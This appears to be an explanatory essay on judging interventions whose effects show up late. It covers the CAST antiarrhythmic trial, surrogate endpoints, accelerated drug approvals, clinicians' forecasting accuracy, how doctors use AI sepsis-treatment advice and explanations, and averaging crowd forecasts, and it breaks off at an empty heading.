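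The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved flecainide in 1985 and encainide in December 1986. It approved them for life-threatening rhythm disorders and for milder ones that caused symptoms, as the trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported in *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias* (1989). Doctors wrote 586,000 prescriptions in 1987 and 790,000 in 1988. An FDA official later said only a small part of this use was for life-threatening disorders.

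The doctors had reasons for doubt. Earlier trials had not shown that such drugs reduced deaths, as DeMets and Friedman point out in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The drugs could also make the heart's rhythm worse in some patients. The FDA's labelling mentioned this risk, but advertisements in medical journals played it down, according to Maloney (1989) in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

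*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) summarises the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that drug companies helped to create the appearance of a consensus. In Holman's account, the FDA and the companies held a conference on whether new drugs had to reduce deaths or only extra beats. Most speakers favoured the easier test, and the FDA accepted it, although several FDA staff acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee a benefit. Leefmann assumes that this account is correct and does not check it. Even without it, the earlier trials showed that the benefit was unproven.

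### The trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in June 1987. Lauer recalls that many doctors thought such a trial unethical because some patients would get a placebo instead of drugs the doctors thought obviously worked. The investigators planned to randomise 4,400 people who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra beats but few or no symptoms.

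In a run-in phase, every patient took one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine, the newest of the three. Patients continued only if a drug suppressed at least 80% of their extra beats. The investigators then randomly assigned each of them to either that drug or a matching placebo. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the run-in and 1,727 had been randomised. This design favoured the drugs, because it excluded people whose rhythm had worsened or who could not tolerate the drugs. It also excluded patients whose extra beats the drugs had failed to suppress, so those patients could not explain a bad result.

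The investigators planned a statistical test for benefit only. Proving harm was not the trial's main aim, and they thought a monitoring board was unlikely to let a harmful trial run long enough to prove harm. The trial's independent board asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a threshold for harm, which it did not expect to need.

The board first saw results in September 1988, with the groups labelled only "Drug X" and "Drug Y". There were 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The board chose not to learn which group was which, because these deaths were only about 5% of the number it expected by the end of the trial. The difference had crossed the threshold for harm, but clinics were slow to report deaths. A complete count would have been 10 against 22, which would not have crossed the threshold. If the board had stopped the trial then,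 its evidence would have weakened as the late reports arrived.

By April 1989 the difference was much clearer. The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these figures after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 | 9 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 | 22 |

Patients on the drugs were about 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), 90% of patients on the drugs were alive after a year, compared with 95% on placebo. The board recommended stopping both drugs after only 15% of the expected events had occurred. On 25 April the FDA restricted both drugs to life-threatening rhythm disorders.

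Moricizine had shown a slightly favourable trend, so the board let that part of the trial continue with a changed run-in. In the first run-in every patient had taken a drug, so the investigators could not tell whether starting treatment was dangerous. In the second run-in they gave half the patients a placebo for the first two weeks. The final count for those two weeks was 17 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo. The board ended the trial in July 1991.

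### Why ordinary practice did not reveal the harm

Doctors who prescribed these drugs soon saw on heart recordings that the extra beats had gone, but the recordings didn't show whether the drugs helped patients survive. Deaths came later, and because these patients had already had a heart attack, each death looked like a result of their heart disease.

At the trial's death rates, an average of one in 20 patients would die within a year without the drugs, and two in 20 with them. A doctor who gave the drugs to 20 such patients would still have a 39% chance of seeing no more than one death that year. The doctor could not have relied on nonfatal rhythm problems as a warning either, because in the trial they were about equally common with and without the drugs.

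Nobody knows how many people the drugs killed outside the trial. Thomas Moore, who wrote the book *Deadly Medicine*, put the number at more than 50,000. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997) tested his claims by comparing drug sales with US death rates from coronary disease. Death rates fell steadily as sales of the two drugs rose and then fell, and the analysis ruled out an excess of 6,000 or more deaths a year. However, total sales of the wider class of drugs did not grow, so the new drugs mostly replaced older ones. If the older drugs were also harmful, replacing them would not have changed the death rate much. The study therefore makes Moore's estimate implausible but does not show that the drugs were safe.

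Sales of flecainide and similar drugs fell by 75% after the trial. Some doctors may now be too cautious about prescribing them. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors applied the trial's findings to kinds of heart disease that the trial did not cover. If so, some patients are missing a useful treatment, and doctors who don't prescribe it have little chance to find that out.

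### How a surrogate can predict death and still mislead

Suppose 5 of every 100 patients with extra heartbeats die each year. A drug that suppresses the extra beats prevents 1 of these deaths but causes 3 others through a different effect, so 7 patients die. An overseer who looks only at heart recordings would count the drug as a success.

The overseer cannot use the correlation between extra beats and death to work out how many deaths suppressing the beats will prevent. If patients with the beats die four times as often as others, and the beats cause the whole difference, then the beats cause 3.75 of every 5 deaths among them. If heart damage causes both the beats and most of the deaths, the correlation is the same but suppression prevents far fewer deaths.

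| Deaths per 100 patients a year | Beats cause few deaths | Beats cause most deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 5 | 5 |
| Prevented by suppressing the beats | 1 | 3.75 |
| Added by the drug's other action | 3 | 3 |
| With the drug | 7 | 4.25 |

*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes several ways in which a surrogate can fail. The surrogate may be only a by-product of the disease, or the disease may also kill by routes that the treatment doesn't affect. A treatment may also help by a route that leaves the surrogate unchanged, in which case overseers would reject a useful treatment. Fleming and DeMets put most weight on side effects unrelated to the disease, such as the extra 3 deaths in the example. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, which reduced deaths from coronary disease by 9% but increased deaths from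 other causes by 24% and total deaths by 1%.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out what a valid surrogate requires. Once you know a patient's surrogate measurements, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell you nothing more about the risk of death. In symbols,

λ(*t* | *S*, *x*) = λ(*t* | *S*),

where λ is the death rate at time *t*, *S* is the history of the surrogate up to then, and *x* is the treatment. The surrogate must also predict death, so λ(*t* | *S*) must differ from λ(*t*). Extra beats met this second requirement, and doctors treated it as if it were enough. The drug in the example fails the first, because it adds deaths that the heart recordings do not reflect.

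The condition applies to a particular comparison of treatments. Prentice notes that blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing blood-pressure drugs but is unlikely to be one for cholesterol drugs. To check the condition for a new drug, researchers have to wait to learn how many people die while taking it, and they use surrogates to avoid that wait.

A surrogate can mislead even when the drug affects survival only through it. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives an invented example in which suppressing irregular beats raises survival from zero to 98% for 30% of patients, but only from 98% to 99% for the other 70%. The drug increases the share of patients with suppressed beats from 2% to 99% in the larger group, but reduces it from 98% to 79% in the smaller group, whose survival depends on suppression. Overall,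 suppression rises from 31% to 93%, while survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%.

Yin and colleagues also derive a test that can rule out this reversal without survival data on the new drug. The surrogate's average effect on survival has to exceed a threshold, which researchers can calculate from earlier patients' outcomes and the new drug's effect on the surrogate. In the example, the effect is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.37, so the test does not rule out the reversal. The test also assumes that the drug affects survival only through the surrogate, and an overseer of a new drug can seldom be sure of that.

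### The case for approving early

Waiting for survival data also leads to deaths when a drug works. If a drug lowers yearly deaths from 5 to 4 per 100 patients, each year of waiting leads to one more death per 100. If it raises them to 7, each year of use causes two more. With these numbers, approving such drugs early saves lives on average only if more than two thirds of them work. If the rest had no effect on deaths, a much smaller share would have to work.

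Some surrogates have proved sound for particular treatments. Fleming and DeMets consider blood pressure a reliable surrogate for low-dose diuretics, which have been shown to prevent strokes and heart attacks as well as lower blood pressure. They also describe a trial in which simvastatin reduced cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

US cancer drugs are a larger test case. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on early signs of benefit, such as shrinking tumours, and the maker must then run a confirmatory trial. Fierce Pharma reports in *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit* that the drug industry's trade group credits the system with early access to treatments for HIV and cancer.

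*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025) examined 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020, each for one use of a drug. There was evidence of longer survival for 27, no such evidence for 30, and no answer yet for 33. Of the 57 with an answer, a little under half had prolonged life. The other 30 did not necessarily shorten life, but patients still bore the side effects and costs.

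Advisory Board (2024) summarises a study of 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, of which only 20 had shown longer survival or better quality of life in confirmatory trials. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to full approval, because many confirmatory trials also use surrogate measures. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports that among 48 conversions in the wider study, 44% rested on the time before the cancer grew or the patient died, and 40% on overall survival. The FDA may therefore grant full approval without learning whether patients live longer.

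Finding out whether an approved drug works can also take years. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) reports that 23 US cancer drug approvals based on trials without a comparison group had been withdrawn, after an average of five years. Another 67 were awaiting confirmation, and 18 of those were overdue.

Congress tried to shorten this delay in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. These rules help overseers get an answer sooner, but a researcher who studied these approvals says in Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) that most confirmatory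 trials still depend on surrogates.

Confirmatory trials can correct mistakes when they measure survival. In September 2026 the FDA withdrew approval for one use of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca after a trial failed to show longer survival, according to Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*. The FDA left its approval for a separate use in place.

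### How well clinicians predict

Doctors who run trials are not much better than chance at predicting whether their own treatments will succeed. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues surveyed 740 lead investigators who had recently registered a trial (*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, 2022). Results on the main outcome were available for 104 of these trials. The investigators on average gave their treatment a 59.6% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit, and 43.3% of the trials showed one.

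The investigators' forecasts had a Brier score (the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened) of 0.25, the same score as always answering 50%. The forecasts did contain some information, since a randomly chosen successful trial had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 76% of the time. Only a sixth of the invited investigators took part, so the results may not be typical.

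Clinicians did better at predicting how long dying patients would live. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022) reports on the PiPS2 study, which followed 1,833 people with incurable cancer in England and Wales. For each patient, a doctor and a nurse agreed on a prediction of days, weeks or months. They were right 61.9% of the time, whereas always predicting "months" would have been right 45% of the time. Their wrong predictions overestimated survival in 503 cases and underestimated it in 194.

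The doctors also gave probabilities of survival, and the averages of these probabilities were close to the actual rates. The last column of the table shows the score of someone who knew the overall survival rate but nothing about individual patients.

| Days ahead | Doctors' average prediction | Actual survival | Doctors' Brier score | Score from the overall rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 83% | 86% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
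| 30 | 58% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 60 | 43% | 43% | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The doctors' scores were 41% better than this benchmark at 7 days but only 25% better at 60 days. When the doctors predicted that a patient would die within a week, they were right 77% of the time, but they identified only 37% of the patients who died in that time.

These clinicians worked under much better conditions for learning than the investigators. Most had examined the patient within the previous three days, and half the patients died within 45 days, whereas an investigator may wait years for the result of one trial. The clinicians also had an easier task, because they were predicting survival rather than the effect of a treatment. A doctor could have predicted correctly that 10 of every 100 patients on encainide or flecainide would die within a year and still have prescribed the drugs, unaware that only 5 would have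 died without them. Doctors who judge an AI system's treatment advice also need to know how many patients would die without the treatment.

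## AI treatment advice for sepsis and the effect of explanations

Sepsis occurs when the body damages its own organs in response to an infection. Besides treating the infection, doctors in intensive care decide every few hours how much fluid to give through a vein and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each time, they have to predict how the treatment will affect the patient. Blood pressure responds within hours, but it may take weeks to learn whether the patient survives. By then the doctors have made dozens of these decisions, so they can learn very little from the outcome about any single dose.

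Doctors vary widely in the doses they choose, and researchers have trained AI systems to recommend doses that a doctor can accept, change or reject. Some systems also explain their recommendations.

### How the AI Clinician learned from hospital records

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described the best known of these systems, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They trained it with reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, and it never treated a patient.

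The researchers divided each record into four-hour periods and described each period by 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. An algorithm then sorted the periods by similarity into 750 groups, which served as the possible patient states. Each action was one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The only reward, given at the end, was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

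By counting how often each action in one state led to each other state, the researchers could estimate the value of an action:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*′) + 0.99 *V*(*s*′)].

Here *T* is the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ after action *a*, *R* is any reward received on reaching *s*′, and *V*(*s*′) is the value of the best action available there. The sum covers all possible next states. The final reward therefore counts towards earlier decisions, so a dose gets a high value if it tends to lead to states from which patients survive, even though nobody observes survival until much later. The AI Clinician recommends the action with the highest value, excluding actions that doctors had rarely tried in that state. Overall, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave.

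### Evaluating advice that nobody has followed

Komorowski and colleagues could not safely try the new policy on patients, so they estimated its results from 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. They averaged the past patients' outcomes, giving more weight to patients whose doses had more closely matched the AI's recommendations. On the scale from −100 to +100, the AI's policy scored 84.5 and the doctors' own decisions scored 56.9. Patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones also had the lowest mortality.

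Critics soon questioned this kind of evaluation. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) examined the treatments the system recommended for individual patients. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) summarise the criticism that the recommendations often depart from what bedside doctors consider sound, possibly because of how the evaluation weights past patients. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, describe evaluation as a severe challenge for all such systems.

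The weights can make an estimate depend on very few patients. A patient's weight is the product of one ratio per period, which is the probability that the AI's policy would choose the dose given, divided by the probability that doctors would. The researchers assumed that the policy follows its own recommendation 99% of the time. If doctors choose the recommended combination half the time and split the rest equally among the other 24, each match multiplies the weight by 1.98 and each mismatch by 0.02. Over 18 periods, only one patient in about 262,000 would match every time. A group of 79,073 patients would probably include no complete match and about five patients with a single mismatch, and whether those few survived would largely determine the estimate. The problem is smaller if doctors agree with the system more than half the time.

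Hospital records also leave out much of what a doctor sees. Suppose 100 patients are in the same recorded state, but 50 look fairly well to a doctor at the bedside and 50 look very ill. Whatever the dose, 10% of the patients who look well and 40% of those who look ill will die. Doctors give a low dose to 40 of the patients who look well and 10 of those who look ill, and a high dose to everyone else.

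| | Looked well | Looked ill | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose | 40 | 10 | 8 | 16% |
| High dose | 10 | 40 | 17 | 34% |

A system that learns only from the records will infer that the low dose halves mortality, even though the dose makes no difference. Adding records from more hospitals will not correct this mistake if doctors everywhere give higher doses to patients who look ill.

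Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the model and chose the one that scored best on Boston records they had set aside. Choosing this way means the winning score could overstate how good the model is, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. They guarded against this by testing the chosen version on other hospitals' records, but that doesn't protect against a bias that all the hospitals share. They also repeated the comparison with 500 different estimates of how doctors had behaved, and the AI's policy was clearly better in 66.4% of them.

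Randomised trials give some reason for caution about the AI Clinician's advice. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, the protocol for a trial of fluids and vasopressors, notes that observational studies had linked more fluid and later vasopressors to worse outcomes, which fits that advice. But in CLASSIC, a large Scandinavian trial that randomly assigned patients to restricted fluids or standard care, restricting fluids did not reduce deaths at 90 days. This does not rule out that the AI Clinician could help by choosing a different dose for each patient.

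### When to start vasopressin

Patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. More recently, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied this narrower question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. They trained a model on 3,608 patients to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with surrogate endpoints such as blood pressure, which gave the model faster feedback.

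They tested the resulting rule on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of them, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine than they were when doctors started it. When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

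This result is less secure than the narrow interval suggests. It was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour periods or gave each part of the reward equal weight. They calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it changed both the likelihood of following the rule and the risk of death by a factor of about 1.5. Illness that a doctor can see but the records omit could plausibly have an effect that large. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study, points out that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had found no significant reduction in deaths. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, cautions in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show that the model makes better decisions than clinicians.

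No individual doctor could settle the question from experience. If 40% of patients die under usual care, an odds ratio of 0.81 would mean that about 35% die instead. A clinical trial designed to the usual standards would need about 1,500 patients in each group to detect this difference.

Trials of vasopressin timing are under way. One, VASSPR, compares a lower and a higher threshold for adding the drug. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and plans for the main measurements to be completed in July 2026. Another, the Cleveland Clinic's CASPER pilot, uses prompts in the electronic health record to assign 300 patients to early or standard treatment. DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* listed it as recruiting in March 2026. The pilot mainly tests whether such prompts can create two groups that start vasopressin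 at different times, and it is too small to show whether starting earlier saves lives. Neither trial tests the learned rule itself. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) notes that few AI systems for clinical decision support are ever evaluated in practice.

### Whether explanations change prescriptions

An explanation could make doctors agree with an AI system more often, help them reject its bad advice, or improve their patients' survival. Researchers have measured agreement and, less often, the rejection of bad advice. None of the experiments below measured the effect on survival, because the doctors treated simulated patients or made new decisions about past cases.

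In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients each, the first four as practice. For each patient, a doctor saw either the medical data alone or the data along with the doses other doctors had given, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could compare their doses.

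| Additional information | Average change in fluid dose (mL per hour) |
|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 |
| AI recommendation | 90 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 |

The AI's recommendations significantly changed the doses of both treatments, but adding an explanation made no substantial difference. The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5 on average, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice. The ratings were a poor indicator of the explanations' effect, as were the students' opinions of the forecasting aids in Brekke and Moxnes's fishery experiment.

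Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues tested their own copy of the AI Clinician with 24 intensive care clinicians, who thought aloud while choosing treatments for four patients. The researchers picked cases in which the AI disagreed with what most doctors had done. Each clinician treated the first patient without AI advice, then saw a recommendation alone, one with the variables behind it, and finally one with a chart of alternative treatments.

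Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it gave the explanation based on variables than when it gave only a recommendation. The explanation also had a more positive effect on their confidence in their own choices. Yet they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time when they saw its recommendation, with or without an explanation, and 33% of the time when they did not see the recommendation. With only 24 decisions in each condition, these percentages could easily be off by 20 points, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The displays also appeared in a fixed order, so their effects can't be separated from the effect of practice. Nagendran and colleagues' larger experiment makes it more likely that explanations of this kind have little effect on prescriptions.

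The transcripts show why a simple measure of agreement can miss the influence of advice. Seven clinicians ignored the AI, and five accepted at least some of its recommendations outright. The other twelve "negotiated", for example by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, or by postponing part of the treatment until they saw how the patient responded.

### Whether doctors reject bad advice

More agreement with AI advice is an improvement only if the advice is good. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly rejected wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In another study they cite, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor advice about psychiatric medication.

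Jabbour and colleagues (2023) obtained a similar result in a randomised study in which clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases, some with help from deliberately biased AI models. The biased models made the clinicians less accurate, and image explanations showing what the models had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. Doctors may also use advice from language models poorly, even after training in how such systems work. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial of doctors with this training, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2026), among the evidence that clinicians often use AI badly.

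Researchers can score diagnoses against a correct answer, but they usually have to rely on expert opinion to judge sepsis doses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) describes a realistic simulation in which doctors examined a mannequin while an experimenter playing the nurse asked them what to prescribe. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with 93% of the designers' judgements about which AI recommendations were safe. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports that doctors in a simulation with six sepsis patients changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's advice. Doctors whose own first doses were unusual were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation, so an unusual first dose does not identify the doctors who most need protection.

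In the largest recent test, the AI's advice to doctors was often poor. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues first evaluated a newer AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its policy scored better than the doctors' overall, but not in some kinds of complex case, such as those where the reasonable treatments differed widely. Doctors need the most help in those cases, and the overall score does not show the weakness.

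The researchers then asked 228 critical care physicians to choose treatments for up to six complex cases, each with 14 to 16 options. Five experienced specialists had already rated every option without seeing the AI's output, and the top-rated options counted as optimal. These ratings are also predictions rather than outcomes. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice, except on one randomly chosen case, which came with no advice.

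| Advice | Optimal choices by doctors | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who were given a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation alone. They did better than unaided doctors too, but that difference was not statistically significant. The clearest result is that poor advice did not make doctors worse on average, as it probably would have if they had simply over-relied on it.

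Doctors who saw the AI's advice over-relied on it to some extent. They chose exactly what it recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for doctors who had not seen it, and there was no clear sign that they held back when the recommendation was poor. But they also used poor advice as a starting point, tending to choose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same fluid with a different amount of vasopressor. These choices were optimal far more often than those further from the recommendation. When the recommendation was good, they chose neighbouring treatments less often than unaided doctors.

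This skill may not carry over to other cases. A doctor who moves part of the way towards a recommendation can do well by luck if the optimal treatment lies next to the recommended one. Participants in the reindeer experiment who chose a herd halfway between two experts' recommendations benefited in the same way. Six cases are too few to show how often doctors would be this lucky.

### Why reasons may not reveal a delayed effect

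The explanations in the two 2023 experiments listed the variables that had placed a patient in a particular state, and so why the AI grouped that patient with certain others. They did not show whether those other patients survived because of the dose they received, which the doctor needs to know to predict the effect of the recommended dose. In the example above, in which 16% of patients died on a low dose and 34% on a high one, an accurate list of variables would be the same whether the dose had caused all of the difference or none of it.

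Doctors can still ask whether an explanation makes medical sense, and many did. One clinician in Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues' study was puzzled to see a blood test for urea on the list instead of the pressure in a large vein near the heart, and spent time guessing where the recommendation came from. This check can catch obvious mistakes, but it favours advice that fits what doctors already believe. Nagendran and colleagues point out that AI may be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors do not know, and explanations based on those patterns are likely to seem implausible. A harmful treatment can also have a plausible explanation. For example, doctors had a convincing reason to expect that suppressing extra heartbeats would prevent deaths, but the treatment proved harmful.

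A comparison of expected outcomes is closer to what the doctor has to judge. The chart of alternative treatments showed an estimated value for each of five options and how often doctors had chosen it. Some clinicians found this persuasive, and one gave up a plan to restart vasopressors after seeing that few others would have done so. But the estimates came from the same records as the recommendation, so they shared its errors. Evidence from a randomised trial would not have this weakness. The doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment rated such evidence as more important than observational evidence for deciding whether to use an AI system.

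Many clinicians preferred to get feedback sooner. Eleven of the 24 said they would collect more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to check whether fluid was likely to help. Others would give some fluid and check again after an hour or two instead of committing to a four-hour plan. This quickly shows an overseer whether the patient's circulation improves, but it cannot show whether the treatment makes survival more likely.

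### Counter-explanations and forced pauses

Most explanations give reasons to accept a recommendation, while a counter-explanation gives reasons why it might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested both kinds of explanation with doctors diagnosing simulated patients and laypeople answering science questions. For each of 30 problems, participants answered on their own, then saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence and could change their answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

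Trust strongly affected how doctors used the AI's next piece of advice. When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct ones, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then varied the explanation according to trust. Showing counter-explanations only when trust was above 8 reduced over-reliance in those moments by 10–23% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20% across the three versions of the experiment, including the one with doctors. Showing supporting explanations only when trust was below 5 reduced under-reliance by 13–31%. But people who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the extra time to think may explain part of that benefit.

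Showing explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made doctors' diagnoses less accurate. The researchers suspect that people who see many misleading explanations stop trusting any of them. An overseer who reviews many proposals therefore has reason to save counter-explanations for the cases most likely to need them.

A pause can help even without new information. When people's trust in the AI was high, Srinivasan and Thomason made them wait 10 seconds after seeing its answer before deciding. The wait reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" for 10 seconds had little effect. Both delays were tested only on laypeople answering science questions, so the evidence that pauses help doctors is indirect.

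These methods would be harder to use for sepsis. The participants learned the correct answer after every problem, so they could adjust their trust, but a doctor who approves a dose may never find out whether it was right. Participants also had to report their trust each time, because the researchers could not infer it accurately enough from their behaviour. A counter-explanation can give a reason for doubt without showing how much the treatment will change the patient's chances.

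A warning can also steer doctors away from good treatments. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues had expected that a list of options to avoid would make doctors reconsider their choices. In cases where following the list would have led to worse decisions, doctors who saw it chose the listed treatments only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for unaided doctors. Showing doctors what other doctors had done may be a better way to make them reconsider. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) reports that this led many clinicians to question their first choice, and recommends testing whether it improves their decisions.

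## Forecasting help from crowds, training and AI models

A doctor may reconsider a dose after seeing what colleagues prescribed. An overseer can use other people's judgement more systematically by asking several people to forecast what an intervention will do and averaging their forecasts.

In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis tested how much averaging forecasts helps. A group of 863 academics had made 9,295 forecasts of the results of seven large randomised experiments, on subjects ranging from psychotherapy in Kenya to mask wearing in the United States. For each experiment, Otis repeatedly drew random groups of forecasters, averaged each group's predictions, and checked whether the average picked the better of two policies. The experiments provided 161 pairs of policies to compare.

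| Forecasters averaged | All pairs | Pairs whose effects differed at the 10% significance level | Two Swedish vaccination policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | | 55% |
| 10 | about 82% | 88% | 95% |
| 30 | 86% | 92% | nearly 100% |

In the Swedish experiment, a payment of about $24 raised vaccination by just over 4 percentage points, while information about the vaccine raised it by 0.7. Only 55% of the experts predicted that the payment would do more. If 11 such experts had voted, the majority would have been right about 63% of the time. Averaging ten experts' predictions did far better. The experts who favoured the payment must therefore have predicted a larger gap than those who favoured information, or many of the others must have predicted a tie. An overseer therefore learns more by asking experts how large each effect will be than by asking them which policy is better.

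These results are more encouraging than Evans and colleagues' finding that only some ways of combining forecasts beat random guessing. Otis had only seven experiments, and many of the pairs overlap, so one unusually predictable policy can count several times. But averaging improved the choice in all seven experiments.

### Why a bigger crowd stops helping

Suppose that each forecast equals the true effect plus an error that all forecasters share and an error of the forecaster's own. If the shared error has variance *s*² and the individual errors are independent with variance *o*², the average of *n* forecasts has a mean squared error of

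*s*² + *o*²/*n*.

A larger crowd reduces only the second term. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) gives a rough idea of how large the two terms are. In its experiment, 208 academics predicted how hard online workers would work at a simple task under 15 different incentives. Individual academics missed by 8% of the average score. The average of their forecasts missed by 5%, which was better than 96% of the individuals.

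Independent errors would almost cancel out across 208 people, so most of the remaining 5% must be shared. If we treat these figures as typical error sizes, *s* = 5 and *o* = √(64 − 25), or about 6.2. The table compares this case with one with no shared error.

| Forecasters averaged | Typical error, partly shared | Typical error, fully independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 3.6% |
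| 30 | 5.1% | 1.5% |
| 208 | 5.0% | 0.6% |

Five forecasters provide about three quarters of the possible improvement, and asking two hundred more adds little. This fits DellaVigna and Pope's finding that averaging just five experts helps a lot.

A large crowd can do worse than a small one. If each expert has a 45% chance of being right, a majority vote of 11 experts is right 37% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right only 16% of the time. The Santa Fe Institute describes research by Mirta Galesic and others showing that moderately sized groups can beat larger ones when experts face mostly easy questions and a few difficult ones. On the difficult questions, where most experts are wrong, a smaller group sometimes gets the right answer by luck.

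If forecasters share a bias that is the same for every proposal, it cancels out when the overseer compares proposals, but not when the overseer decides whether a single proposal is worth its cost. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, online workers predicted the amount of effort under different incentives much less accurately than academics did, but their average forecast ranked the incentives better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 against 0.83 for the academics. A crowd may therefore help an overseer pick the best of several proposals without showing whether any of them deserves approval.

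### Selecting and preparing forecasters

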